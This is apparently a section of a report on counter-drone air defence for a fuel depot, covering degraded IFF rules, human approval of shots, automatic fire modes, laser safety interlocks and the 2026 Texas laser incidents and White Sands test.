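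A crew can detect a failing IFF system by regularly querying aircraft whose identity it already knows. One missed reply means little, but a site could declare IFF degraded after two misses in any ten queries. A healthy system that misses 1% of replies would trigger this rule by mistake in only about 0.4% of ten-query sets, while a faulty system that misses 30% would trigger it in about 85%. These figures assume independent misses. An intermittent fault may cause misses in clusters, so crews should spread the checks out over time.

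The site needs to decide in advance what changes once identification is degraded. A workable rule might have these parts:

- Every display shows a warning, and the crew tells the next watch and neighbouring units.
- The crew stops treating a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft is hostile.
- Weapons free no longer applies to any kind of aircraft that friendly forces may be flying, and the crew needs positive evidence of hostility before it fires, except in self-defence.
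- The crew confirms by voice which friendly aircraft are still airborne.
- Alarms and orders to take cover continue at their usual low threshold.
- Normal rules return only after the system passes a set number of queries to known aircraft.

The self-defence exception needs careful wording. The Gettysburg crew believed it was facing incoming missiles, so a rule that simply allowed self-defence might have permitted the same shots. Whenever there is time, the site could require one more piece of evidence even for shots in self-defence, such as a second sensor's track or a voice check with the carrier or airfield.

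A stricter rule for firing will sometimes let a real attacker get closer. Trials with degraded identification friend or foe (IFF) should therefore include hostile tracks as well as friendly ones, and testers should report how many attacks the crew stopped in time.

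## Deciding which steps need a person's approval

After the depot's crew has identified a track as well as it can, an officer or the software still has to permit the shot. A system that cannot fire until a person approves has a human in the loop, while one that fires by itself unless a person stops it has a human on the loop.

Not everyone uses these terms the same way. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of automation in 28 air-defence systems, lists five levels of control. A person may deliberate about each target, choose from a list that software suggests, approve a target that software has selected, or have a limited time to veto it. At the lowest level, nobody is involved. The study classifies approving a software-selected target as "on the loop", because the person only reacts to the machine's choice, whereas the definitions above classify it as "in the loop".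 Whichever label is used, an evaluator should therefore find out what the system does if nobody touches the controls.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | Time to answer | If nobody answers | What still stops a wrong shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every shot | One track and the evidence for it | Until the effector can no longer stop the drone in time | No shot | The person's refusal |
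| Separate approval of launch and strike | The track, then whatever the interceptor reports | Longer, because the interceptor follows the target | No launch, or no strike | A second chance to refuse |
| Approval of a group or a time window | A cluster of tracks, or only the expected traffic | Until the first shot is needed | No shots | Limits on the group or period, and a cease-fire order |
| Automatic fire with a veto | A target that the system has already chosen | Often a few seconds | The system fires | The software's firing criteria, and a quick veto |

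### Approval at launch and before the strike

In a test at a disused airbase in late September 2026, the Dutch software company Intelic required a person's approval for one step. According to Military Times' *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems ‘talk’ on Ukraine’s battlefield* (2026), Intelic's software combined data from several companies' radars, cameras and other sensors and flagged a mock target as an enemy attack. After a reconnaissance drone checked the target using image recognition, a person approved the launch of an AI-guided interceptor. Intelic's chief executive said the process could be fully autonomous.

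The person had more information than a radar mark, but software had made both checks. If the control panel displayed only the label "enemy drone", the person could do little but accept it. A test with one mock attacker also cannot show whether the system would have fired on a friendly drone. If the approval is optional, as the chief executive's remark suggests, the evaluator needs to know who can switch it off and whether the system records the change.

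The operator of LITAVR, an interceptor from the Ukrainian company F-Drones, makes two decisions. Interfax-Ukraine reports that the operator presses Start to launch the interceptor and Intercept to permit the strike. After launch, the interceptor flies itself toward coordinates supplied by a radar. A few hundred metres from the target, it slows down and follows the target until the operator confirms the strike. It destroyed its target in a field test, and the company was still planning combat tests.

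Following the target gives the operator more time. Suppose the interceptor reaches an attack drone 10 km from the depot, and the crew must stop the drone 564 metres out, the distance used in Sandia's example. At 50 metres per second, roughly the speed of a propeller-driven Shahed-136, the drone takes a little over three minutes to fly between those points. At 130 metres per second, it takes 73 seconds. The interceptor needs some of that time for its final approach, but the operator still has longer than most launch decisions allow. A mistaken launch also becomes less serious, although an interceptor following a light aircraft is still a hazard.

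The usefulness of the second decision depends on what the operator can see. F-Drones offers two- and three-dimensional displays of the interception. Live video could reveal a mistake by the software, whereas a computer drawing of a drone only shows what the software has concluded. The company also says operators can confirm a strike from anywhere in the world, so the approval may depend on a long-distance communications link. Testers should cut that link while the interceptor is following its target and check that the interceptor does not strike.

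### Approval of a group or a period

When many drones arrive together, an officer may have time for only one decision about all of them. Even if each of 20 tracks has only an independent 1% chance of being harmless, there is an 18% chance that the group includes at least one harmless aircraft. The display should highlight the most doubtful tracks so that the officer can exclude them. The software should also lock the list when the officer approves it, so that an aircraft that flies into the group later needs a separate decision.

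When an approval covers a time window, the officer may not see any target before giving it. A weapons free order works this way while it is in force. The officer has to judge what traffic to expect, usually from the airspace plan. If a friendly drone returns late or the plan changes, the approval may no longer make sense, so the approval needs an expiry time and a quick way to cancel it.

### Automatic fire with a veto

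Warships have had automatic guns for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun that entered service in 1980, is a last defence against missiles that get past a ship's other weapons. An operator can fire it manually. It also has an automatic mode, in which it detects, evaluates, tracks and engages a target and then assesses whether the target was destroyed, according to the U.S. Navy's public fact sheet *MK 15* (2021). The crew's main decision is whether to switch on automatic mode.

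The gun's effective range is about 1.5 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses that distance in five seconds, which leaves almost no time for a person to approve the shot. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 30 seconds, so an operator may well have time to approve it. The argument for automatic fire against missiles therefore does not apply to every drone the gun can hit.

Patriot, which shot down two coalition aircraft in 2003, also has an automatic mode. Bode and Watts report that once the crew sets the system to "ready", it can fire without further human action, and operators have only seconds to veto a shot. But they also quote a description of this mode in which a person still has to make the final launch decision. The two descriptions disagree about whether the system would launch if the operator did nothing. An evaluator can test this by running the system against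 a simulated target, with the weapons disabled, and having the operator do nothing.

A rule requiring approval does not always prevent a shot. Before an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Flight PS752 in 2020, the crew's operator tried to get permission from higher command but could not get through. The crew had about ten seconds to interpret its radar data, and fired without permission. An order to wait works only if a frightened crew obeys it. A system that physically cannot fire without permission removes that risk, but leaves the crew defenceless if the link fails during a real attack. The site has to decide beforehand who can approve a shot when the usual person is out of reach.

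### Tying an approval to one threat

An approval is safer if it covers a single target and soon expires. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, tried this in a simulation. Two flying drones and a ground vehicle guarded a stretch of coast against one small intruder. The system could send an interceptor only after four steps:

1. Radar and a radio-frequency receiver both report a drone within three seconds of each other.
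2. A camera confirms it within another three seconds. The system then treats the threat as confirmed for ten seconds, and each new confirmation starts another ten.
3. A supervisor authorizes a response to that particular threat. The authorization lasts 15 seconds.
4. The software checks that the threat and the authorization refer to the same target and are both still valid.

The system launched a mission in all 20 runs at each setting when the supervisor authorized it 0, 5 or 10 seconds after the first confirmation, but never when the authorization came after 20 seconds. The camera could see the intruder for only about 8.5 seconds, and the last confirmation expired ten seconds later, so the supervisor had about 18.5 seconds to authorize a launch. In another 20 runs the supervisor refused, and the system launched nothing even though it confirmed the threat an average of 43 times per run.

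The expiry time therefore sets the supervisor's deadline, and Borghoff and colleagues recommend choosing it with the expected decision time in mind. A longer limit gives the supervisor more time but allows the system to act on older evidence. The simulated intruder flew at 6 metres per second, so it moved only 60 metres in ten seconds. A drone flying at 130 metres per second would move 1.3 km in that time. Designers would need a much shorter limit for fast drones, which already leave a supervisor the least time.

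The simulation also exposed a problem with reusing approvals. While an approval lasted, the system could issue repeated missions against the same target. In an early version, this sent both flying drones after one intruder, and they collided. An approval should therefore specify the target and how many interceptors or shots it covers.

The researchers programmed the delays and answers in these runs, so no person took part. The software also generated its sensor reports from the intruder's true position. The results show that the timing rules work as intended, but not whether an approval could pass to the wrong object after a tracking error. If the depot's tracker lost a quadcopter and attached its track number to a gull, the approval might transfer to the gull, so any break in the track should cancel the approval.

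### The JIATF 401 handbook

According to Inside Unmanned Systems, JIATF 401's June 2026 handbook defines automation as handling routine, repetitive tasks, such as tracking objects or directing sensors toward them. It distinguishes this from autonomy, which depends on the situation and is limited by the rules of engagement, the risk to civilians and legal accountability. JIATF 401 expects to allow more autonomy in contested combat zones than in defence of the homeland. The handbook describes AI as a way to sort data and flag anomalies, and leaves people to decide what to engage.

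The lower allowance at home makes sense. Commercial UAV News' *The Rising Threat Landscape* notes that a drone delivering a package can look identical to one delivering a bomb, and that American law protects everyone and everything below the drone. But the handbook cannot settle what a particular site may do. Small Wars Journal's *Rethinking Counter-UAS* (2026) praises it as an introduction but warns that it does not replace doctrine, technical specifications or a review of legal authority.

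The line between routine tasks and decisions is also less clear in practice than the handbook suggests. Software that ranks tracks influences which ones an officer examines, and software that points the camera influences what evidence the officer gets. At Tower 22, the crew kept its camera on a friendly drone while the hostile one approached. An evaluator should test track ranking and camera pointing as part of the firing decision, even if a person always gives the final approval.

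### Whether people are too slow

Some officials and engineers argue that a person cannot keep up with fast or massed drones. In ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021), a US Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements acknowledged that a swarm might one day require faster decisions than one person could make, though policy at the time required a person to authorize the engagement. Jet-propelled drones may leave a commander only a few seconds to decide, according to Intelic's chief executive in Military Times. Having a human in the loop sometimes makes a system work less well, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, as with ship defences that must react faster than a person can.

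How true this is at the depot depends on the time budget. Suppose its radar detects drones at 4.5 km, the software takes eight seconds to confirm one, and the interceptor takes ten seconds to stop it. The drone must again be stopped at least 564 metres away. The table shows how much time is left for a person to decide, and how many ten-second approvals one officer could give in that time if the drones arrived together.

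| Drone speed | Time left for a person | Ten-second approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 19 m/s (hobby drone) | 189 seconds | 18 |
| 50 m/s (propeller-driven attack drone) | 61 seconds | 6 |
| 130 m/s (fast drone) | 12 seconds | 1 |

On these figures, one officer can comfortably examine a single hobby drone or a single propeller-driven one, but cannot deal separately with ten propeller-driven drones or two fast ones. If the radar detected the fast drone at 3.5 km instead, less than five seconds would remain. So the claim holds for some attacks, and a site should not give up individual approval for all drones just because of the fastest ones.

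Removing the person may also save less time than it seems. An Intelic engineer quoted by LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site summarizing a Reuters report, said that human communication in Ukraine can take several minutes between detecting a drone and trying to shoot it down. Some units there still pass decisions by phone or chat app. At 50 metres per second, a drone flies 9 km during three minutes of calls and 500 metres during a ten-second approval. A shared display could cut most of the delay and still leave the decision to an officer.

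But adding an approval can make a weapon useless against the fastest targets. After the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot crews needed authorization from an air force controller before each engagement. The US Army psychologist John Hawley, quoted by Bode and Watts, wrote that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for the extra step.

A fully automatic system can be fast without being accurate. In Defence Industry Europe's *Fortem conducts autonomous counter-drone swarm test using AI-powered SkyDome system*, the manufacturer Fortem describes intercepting several drones at once without human control. That addresses the problem of many drones attacking at once, but a buyer would still need to know what the system does when a police drone or a light aircraft is flying among the attackers.

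### Whether approval is control in name only

Critics of automated air defence worry more about whether the operator can judge the target than about whether a person fires the weapon. Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful human control: the operator must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to examine the system's decisions instead of simply trusting them. The operator must also be able to abort the attack.

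More time alone does not satisfy these conditions. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide, five times as long as the depot's officer has for a fast drone. But the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the jet had not answered the IFF query. The crew did not know enough about the weaknesses of either check to question the result. It also trusted the system too much, because its training had taught it to.

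Bode (2026), in *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, calls it nominal control when a person appears to perform a legal or safety function but lacks the time, information or mental capacity to do it. The law can permit this. Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a ballistic missile defence system uses lethal fire, but does not define the phrase. Hawley thought the military could meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

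Evidence from failures cannot show how often approval works, though. Bode and Watts examined incidents in which air defences shot down civilian or friendly aircraft, but an operator who correctly refuses to fire rarely prompts an investigation. Commercial UAV News reports one such refusal, from a former US Navy pilot. Off Lebanon in 1983, controllers sent the pilot toward an unidentified aircraft approaching the carrier and authorized arming the fighter's missiles. The pilot flew close enough to identify the aircraft as a friendly Learjet that had strayed from its training area, and did not fire.

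The pilot could do this because the fighter provided evidence the ship lacked. Bode similarly recommends that people using AI be able to check its output against other sources and challenge it. At the depot, the officer might see the camera image beside the software's label, the time of the last IFF reply and any conflicting sensor readings. With only five seconds, the officer could probably read just one of these, so the display would have to start with the strongest evidence against firing.

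Evaluators can measure whether requiring a person's approval makes the system safer. In the earlier example with independent errors, the radar and camera checks left 98 drones and ten harmless objects flagged. An officer who refuses to fire on eight of the ten harmless objects makes the system much safer, while one who refuses only one adds little protection, even if the rules require human control. The evaluator also has to count how many of the 98 drones the officer wrongly lets through.

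Governments have not settled how much human control to require. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that the United States and Russia pressed for changes to the section on human judgement and control in a non-binding text shortly before the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on it in September 2026. Lee also sees difficulty in combining a high degree of autonomy with meaningful human control in *How would a drone wall help stop incursions into European airspace*.

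### Approving conditions in advance

An officer could address both sides' concerns by approving the conditions for a shot before an attack, when there are hours to examine them, and letting the system act quickly when a track meets them. Rules of engagement already set conditions in advance for people. The U.S. Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 Publishes Counter-Drone Handbook* likewise stresses giving troops the knowledge and permissions to respond in real time.

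A strike drone tested in Sweden in January 2026 worked within limits of this kind. TechRadar reports that people set limits for the mission and started it, and the drone then ranked the objects it found, chose an armoured vehicle and attacked it. A pilot stayed connected throughout but did not intervene. The target was a ground vehicle on a test range, so the test gives little evidence of how well a system can tell aircraft apart in busy airspace.

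For the depot, the officer might approve automatic interception only under these conditions:

- The target is a small fixed-wing aircraft flying toward the depot at more than 80 metres per second.
- Radar and camera agree on what it is.
- No known friendly drone or crewed aircraft is within 5 km.
- The system may launch no more than four interceptors, and the approval lasts 30 minutes.
- A sensor fault, an IFF fault or a call to cease fire cancels the approval at once.

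Bode and Watts would probably not consider approving the criteria in advance sufficient, because they think control at the moment of use is decisive. The Tornado shootdown supports their caution. The jet met all of Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were based on the many types in use worldwide rather than on the threat from Iraq. Approving those criteria in advance would have allowed the same mistake. Similarly, a rule based on the Learjet's course and its absence from the plan could have led to the aircraft being shot down off Lebanon.

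The evaluator can look for such mistakes by running the conditions against recorded traffic. With 1,000 harmless tracks a week, ten weeks of recordings contain 10,000. If none meets the conditions, the true share of harmless tracks that would meet them is probably below 0.03%, at 95% confidence and assuming independent tracks. If the rule were active all year, it could cause up to 16 wrongful engagements. If it were active only 1% of the time, in similar traffic, the upper limit would fall to about one every six years. The depot might still find that too high, but a 30-minute approval is much safer than a permanent one because the rule is active for so much less time.

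Slower drones leave enough time for individual approval, so the depot has little reason to include them in the automatic rule. A fast-moving track that fails any of the conditions should also go to the officer. If the officer cannot answer in time, the system should hold fire and sound the alarm so that people can take cover.

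## Clearing the airspace and blocking unsafe shots

Even after the depot's crew has judged the approaching quadcopter hostile and the officer has approved a shot, the shot may be unsafe because of what is behind or below the drone. A person or device has to check that no aircraft is near the line of fire, that wreckage will not land on people, that the weapon is not pointing in a forbidden direction and that air traffic control knows what is happening. The crew can make some of these checks in the last second before firing, but has to arrange others days ahead.

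### What has to be clear

A bullet that misses keeps going, and so does a laser beam that passes its target. If the depot's crew aims a laser 10 degrees above the horizon at a drone 1 km away, the beam is about 180 metres up at the drone. It is 880 metres up at 5 km, where light aircraft fly, and 3.5 km up at 20 km. In October 2024, a test official at US Northern Command, which coordinates military counter-drone work in the United States, called the beam's effect beyond the target the biggest concern about lasers. The official mentioned aircraft, satellites and hikers on a hill (Altman, 2026, *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example*).

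The line of fire has to stay clear for the whole engagement. An airliner at 250 metres per second covers 2 km in eight seconds, so a check made only when the operator fires could be out of date before a laser stops firing. The crew can switch off a laser partway through, but the check for a gun has to predict where every nearby aircraft will be until the last round lands, because bullets can't be recalled.

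Wreckage rarely falls straight down. Without air resistance, a hobby drone that loses power at a height of 100 metres while flying at 19 metres per second would fall for 4.5 seconds and land 86 metres ahead. One that loses power at 300 metres while flying at 130 metres per second would land about 1 km ahead. Air resistance shortens these distances, but a drone with intact wings may glide. The crew therefore has to check the ground ahead of the drone as well as beneath it. If the depot's crew stops the fast drone 564 metres out, the distance used in Sandia's example, the wreck and its explosives could still reach the fuel tanks.

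Lasers leave no missile debris to manage, which the manufacturer AeroVironment (2026) counts as an advantage, but the drone itself still falls.

The firing arc is the range of directions in which the weapon may fire. At the depot, it might exclude the tanks, the staff building and a nearby road. Errors in the weapon's measured position or heading shift these limits. If a vehicle-mounted laser's measured heading is off by two degrees, the edge of a forbidden zone 1 km away shifts by 35 metres, so the crew should check the alignment after every move.

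If a site notifies air traffic control, controllers can route aircraft around it or close the airspace. American law requires federal agencies with counter-drone powers to coordinate with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator (letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). A phone call after the alarm would probably be too late for a drone that arrives in 30 seconds, so the site needs a standing arrangement with controllers.

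### How an interlock works

An interlock is an automatic device that blocks firing when a safety condition is not met. AeroVironment's *Can a Laser Weapon Operate Safely in Civilian Airspace?* (2026) describes the one on LOCUST, a counter-drone laser that the US Army uses in a vehicle-mounted version called AMP-HEL. When the operator presses the fire button, the system checks that the laser is pointing away from the keep-out zones, that its subsystems are working within safe limits, that it is locked onto a target, that the safety switches are engaged and that the software checks have passed. If any of these checks fails, the laser does not fire.

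The command system that sends data to the laser also combines radar, aircraft transponders and other sensors into one picture of the airspace, and blocks the shot if a protected aircraft or restricted area is too close. The safety systems keep checking while the beam is on and can switch it off in a fraction of a second.

Astronomers have used a simpler interlock for years. Some observatories shine lasers into the sky to help correct the blurring caused by the atmosphere, and they must avoid hitting aircraft. Coles, Murphy and colleagues (2009), in *A Radio System for Avoiding Illuminating Aircraft with a Laser Beam*, describe a device with two antennas aligned with the laser. One receives transponder signals from a wide area of sky and the other from a narrow one. A powerful or nearby transponder raises both readings equally, so the ratio between them depends only on how far the aircraft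 is from the beam's direction:

angle from the beam is small when (power in narrow antenna / power in wide antenna) is high

When the ratio passes a set limit, a shutter blocks the laser. The device does not need to know the aircraft's distance or identity.

An interlock should be designed so that any fault leaves the weapon blocked. Engineers usually achieve this by requiring a continuous "permit" signal. If a cable breaks, the power fails or a computer freezes, the signal stops and the weapon cannot fire. A design that needs a signal to block the shot is dangerous because a broken cable would leave the weapon free to fire.

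A receiver that has stopped working but still appears to be connected is harder to catch, because its output looks the same as that of a working receiver that has detected no aircraft. The interlock therefore needs both a report of no aircraft and proof that the receiver works, such as a regular test signal.

| Check | What the interlock or crew needs | What should count as "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft near the line of fire | Transponder signals, radar tracks and their ages | Old data, or a receiver that has failed its self-test |
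| People under the wreckage | Drone's height, speed and heading, and a map of occupied areas | Unknown height, or an out-of-date map |
| Firing arc | Weapon's position, heading and elevation | No alignment check since the last move |
| Weapon and target lock | Subsystem status and a steady track | A broken track, even if the tracker finds the object again |
| Air traffic coordination | Confirmation that the agreed airspace measures are in force | An expired or unconfirmed arrangement |

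AeroVironment says its system will not fire until it has verified every condition, which implies that missing data will block a shot. An evaluator can test this with the weapon disabled by disconnecting each input in turn, and then by freezing each one so that it keeps sending its last value.

Blocking by default makes sense near an airport because a mistaken shot could kill everyone on a passenger plane, and the crew still has time to sound the alarm if a shot is blocked. The argument is weaker at a forward position with no civil aircraft nearby, where a faulty sensor could block a needed shot and leave soldiers undefended. A commander there may want an override. If so, the evaluator needs to know who can use it, which checks it removes and whether the system records its use.

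### Two laser shots in Texas

In February 2026 American agencies twice fired an AMP-HEL near the Mexican border at objects that were not hostile drones.

The first shot came early in the month near Fort Bliss, an Army base at El Paso. The Pentagon had lent the laser to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose officers fired at what they thought was a drug cartel's drone. The FAA was still assessing the laser's danger to aircraft. It had warned the Pentagon that it would have to close the airspace if it didn't get enough time and information, according to a New York Times report that Altman quotes. Pentagon and FAA officials had planned to meet about the issue later that month, The Texas Tribune reported.

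The FAA closed the airspace over El Paso late on 10 February, saying the closure would last ten days, but reopened it within hours. Airlines cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures. Medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away, according to Boise State Public Radio's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026).

Accounts differ on what, if anything, the laser hit, and no official account has settled the question. The administration first said that the authorities had neutralized a cartel drone. An official later told NPR that CBP had shot down what now appeared to be a Mylar party balloon, and DefenseScoop's *Senators criticize agencies over dual counter-drone incidents in Texas* (2026) reported that the object was later said to be balloons. But the Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection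 drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the first firing did not hit a target.

The second shot was near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. Soldiers shot down a CBP drone that seemed threatening and was flying in military airspace. A preliminary internal report found that CBP had not told the military it was flying the drone there, so the soldiers treated it as unknown, according to a New York Times report cited in FLYING Magazine's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure*. The agencies said that no commercial aircraft were nearby. The FAA then barred flights below 18,000 feet over a small area around the town, a restriction due to last until late June.

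Reports also disagree on the dates. NPR's source placed the first shot in the week of the closure, while Altman placed it a week earlier. Reuters (2026) dated the El Paso closure to 18 February and the second shot to 25 February. The closure date must be wrong, since several outlets had reported the closure by 12 February. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) dates the second shot to Thursday 26 February, which matches the start of the flight restriction that evening. The agencies' own logs would be a better source for an evaluator's timeline, if they ever become available.

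### The White Sands test

The military and the FAA tested the laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 7 and 8 March. DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test* (2026) gives the fullest public account, mostly from Colonel Scott McLellan, deputy director of the JIATF 401 task force.

In one part of the test, the testers measured damage by firing the laser at the grounded fuselage of a Boeing 767 from various distances. At the laser's maximum effective range, an exposure of up to eight seconds caused no structural damage, according to a task force spokesperson.

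On the second day, officials tested the interlock by flying several aircraft behind simulated enemy targets while the laser tracked those targets. The interlock detected the aircraft's ADS-B broadcasts and prevented the operator from firing. McLellan said this worked in several scenarios and at several ranges, with friendly, unknown and threat aircraft.

The most persuasive result was unplanned. The laser was tracking a target without firing when it suddenly shut down, and the testers did not know why. They later found that it had picked up the signal of an aircraft approaching Albuquerque. The aircraft was far beyond the laser's reach but within about one degree of the laser's aim. The incident is good evidence that the shutoff works outside a rehearsed scenario. McLellan called it a "tipping point" for the evaluation.

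Outsiders cannot judge from the test how reliable the shutoff is, because the agencies did not release the results or the number of passes. If the aircraft had made 30 independent passes (a hypothetical figure) without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. AeroVironment's record of engaging more than a thousand drone targets without incident does not establish the shutoff's reliability either. If most of those engagements took place over empty ranges, the interlock rarely had an aircraft to detect.

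The fuselage result is reassuring about structural damage, especially since the fuselage stood still, while an airliner in flight would normally cross the beam in well under a second. But a light aircraft close to the target could be nearer to the laser than the laser's maximum effective range, and its skin and windows differ from an airliner's.

The defence analyst Stacie Pettyjohn warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *El Paso Airspace Shutdown Is ‘Case Study’ in Complexity of Counter-Drone Ops* that a laser could blind an airliner's pilots and cause an accident without destroying the aircraft. AeroVironment points out that the beam spreads after its focus and loses about 90% of its intensity within a few hundred metres. This makes it much less able to burn metal, but eyes are far more sensitive. *The ALFA Laser*, a paper on an observatory's laser, warns that even a widened 4-watt beam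 could distract a pilot for several minutes. The AMP-HEL produces 20,000 watts. The comparison is rough because the weapon's beam, unlike the observatory's, is invisible, but near-infrared light can also injure the retina.

DroneLife (2026) reports that the evaluation also considered pilot visibility and avionics (an aircraft's electronics). Without the results, outsiders cannot tell at what distance the beam becomes safe for eyes.

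### The agreement of 10 April

On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced that it had completed its safety assessment and signed an agreement with the Department of War. It concluded that proper safety controls were in place and that the laser did not pose "undue risk" to passenger aircraft. In the same statement, the FAA's administrator said such systems "do not present an increased risk to the flying public", which is a stronger claim because a risk can increase and still be acceptable.

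The agencies did not publish the agreement. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) reports that JIATF 401 declined to provide a copy but said the framework would apply from the start to any counter-drone system used in the United States. WTOP News' *FAA says proper use of anti-drone lasers that prompted Texas airspace closures* (2026) reports that the public statement did not specify the safeguards.

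DroneLife describes the agreement as approving use of the laser in advance under defined conditions, without an immediate airspace closure. The FAA mentions no such terms in its statement, only that the military will continue to coordinate with it. *US military eyes high-energy ‘laser dome’ for domestic air defense* (Military Times, 2026) adds that the agreement does not appear to settle who makes the final decision on a shot when the military, CBP and the FAA all have authority in the same area.

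### Whether the interlock would have prevented the Texas errors

The interlock would probably not have prevented either shot, and it may well have been working both times. The same type of laser fired in both incidents, and AeroVironment describes the votes as part of the system's hardware and software, but nobody has published how the February units were set up.

Because a party balloon carries no transponder, every vote would have been yes if the laser was working properly, locked on and pointing in a permitted direction, with no aircraft nearby. None of the votes AeroVironment lists checks whether the target is a drone. The recognition checks do that, and they had already failed.

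An interlock could have protected the CBP drone if the drone had broadcast a signal that the laser recognized as friendly, or if its flight had been in the shared airspace picture. But most small drones do not broadcast ADS-B, and CBP had not told the military about the flight, so a check against a list of friendly flights would not have identified it.

Altman reports that the Pentagon had already loosened its rules on sharing drone tracks with the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, in guidance announced in January. At Fort Hancock, the missing information had to go from Homeland Security to the Pentagon. A better safeguard would be a shared feed that every agency's drones must join before takeoff, with the laser blocked whenever the feed is down. The crew would still need to call the other agencies about an unknown drone when time allows, because someone will eventually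 forget to connect a drone to the feed.

An interlock could also have enforced coordination with the FAA. If the laser near Fort Bliss had needed a current electronic permit confirming that the safety review was complete and the airspace measures were in force, it would have stayed locked. That would have avoided the sudden closure at El Paso, but the officers could still have fired at the balloon once the permit was issued.

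The White Sands test addressed the FAA's main worry, that the beam might hit an aircraft with people in it, but it gave little evidence about the mistakes that had led to the shots.

### Aircraft that a transponder check can miss

Coles and colleagues note that "most" aircraft must carry transponders. An interlock that reads only transponders cannot protect a glider without one, or any aircraft whose transponder is broken or switched off. People on a hillside do not carry transponders, so their protection depends on the keep-out zones.

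Delays in position data create another gap. At 10 km, a protected zone one degree wide is only about 175 metres across. An airliner moving at 250 metres per second crosses it in 0.7 seconds, so it could enter and leave the zone in the second after a position report. The zone needs a margin that allows for the aircraft's speed and the age of the data.

Other sensors can cover some of these cases. *Gemini MCAO Control System* describes an observatory's plan for three layers of aircraft detection: an infrared camera aligned with the laser that automatically shuts the laser off, two all-sky cameras that give a warning, and a radar feed from nearby airports. The infrared camera would be particularly useful for a weapon because it does not depend on the aircraft's equipment, though it would work less well in fog or cloud.

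AeroVironment says its command system also uses radar. But the public accounts of White Sands describe shutoffs triggered by ADS-B, so they do not show whether radar alone would have stopped the laser. Testers could find out by feeding the system a simulated radar track of a light aircraft with no transponder. They should also check whether the laser's own vote and the command system's vote use the same receiver, because one fault in a shared receiver could disable both.

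### The cost of blocking too often

An aircraft that the beam could not have reached triggered the unplanned shutdown at White Sands, and the testers did not immediately know the cause. During an attack, a crew in the same position might waste its remaining seconds looking for a fault. The display should show which vote blocked the shot and, if possible, when the line of fire will be clear.

Observatories have dealt with this problem for longer. *The ALFA Laser* set a limit of 0.1 false alarms per hour because each one shut off the beam and could waste many minutes of observing. Observatories can lose far more time to real aircraft. According to *US Adaptive Optics Roadmap to Achieve Astro2020* (2024), Maunakea in Hawaii has fewer than five overflights a month, but some observatories near airports on the US mainland tend not to schedule laser work in the first half of the night because closures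 are frequent.

A drone-defence crew cannot postpone an engagement until the airspace is quieter. Suppose an aircraft passes behind the depot's main approach every five minutes and blocks the laser for 15 seconds, and the laser needs eight clear seconds to destroy a drone. An engagement that starts at a random moment has about an 8% chance of being blocked or interrupted. While the crew waits out a full 15-second block, a hobby drone flies 285 metres, and a faster drone at 130 metres per second flies almost 2 km.

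Faulty votes also block safe shots. If each of five independent checks wrongly rejects 2% of safe shots, the interlock blocks about 10% of them. With ten checks, it blocks about 18%. Crews who face too many needless blocks may try to bypass the interlock, which would be worse than using a slightly less cautious one.

One solution is to ignore aircraft beyond a set distance, which would have kept the laser running at White Sands. That limit has to be the distance at which the beam becomes safe for pilots' eyes, which the published results do not give. Another solution is to place the laser where its usual line of fire does not cross a flight path. The depot should also have a second way to stop drones, such as a net, and a rule for sounding the alarm as soon as the laser is blocked.

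### What Congress and the agencies did next

Leaders of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FAA acknowledged serious failures between their agencies at a closed briefing on 4 March, according to the letter Senator Maria Cantwell sent them a week later. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that using the laser without adequate FAA coordination had probably broken the law. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chair, also said coordination had fallen far short.

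The legal dispute is over what "coordination" requires. *Duckworth Demands Joint Investigation into Trump Administration’s Failures* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, 2026) says that a Pentagon nominee claimed 14 months of coordination before the El Paso incident and argued that the military did not need FAA approval. Duckworth replied that the same law requires a risk-based assessment before the military uses its counter-drone powers, and that the FAA said it had not received the data to complete one. Both claims could be true, since the military and the FAA could have met for 14 months without the FAA completing the assessment.

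Cantwell asked for the FAA's safety analysis by 25 March, but the FAA had not yet briefed Congress when the agreement was announced on 10 April. On 13 March Duckworth asked the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of three departments to investigate jointly. No report from them appears to be public.

The Army put the laser back into use on the border on 24 August, and it disabled 11 drones in its first ten days, according to Eurasia Review's *U.S. Builds Momentum Shooting Down Drones Along Southern Border* (2026). In November Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited the border as proof that lasers can operate safely alongside civilian aviation. MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety* mentions a temporary flight restriction along the southern border. If it covered the laser's area, the operation was safe partly because aircraft were kept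 away, and the interlock needed to block fewer shots.

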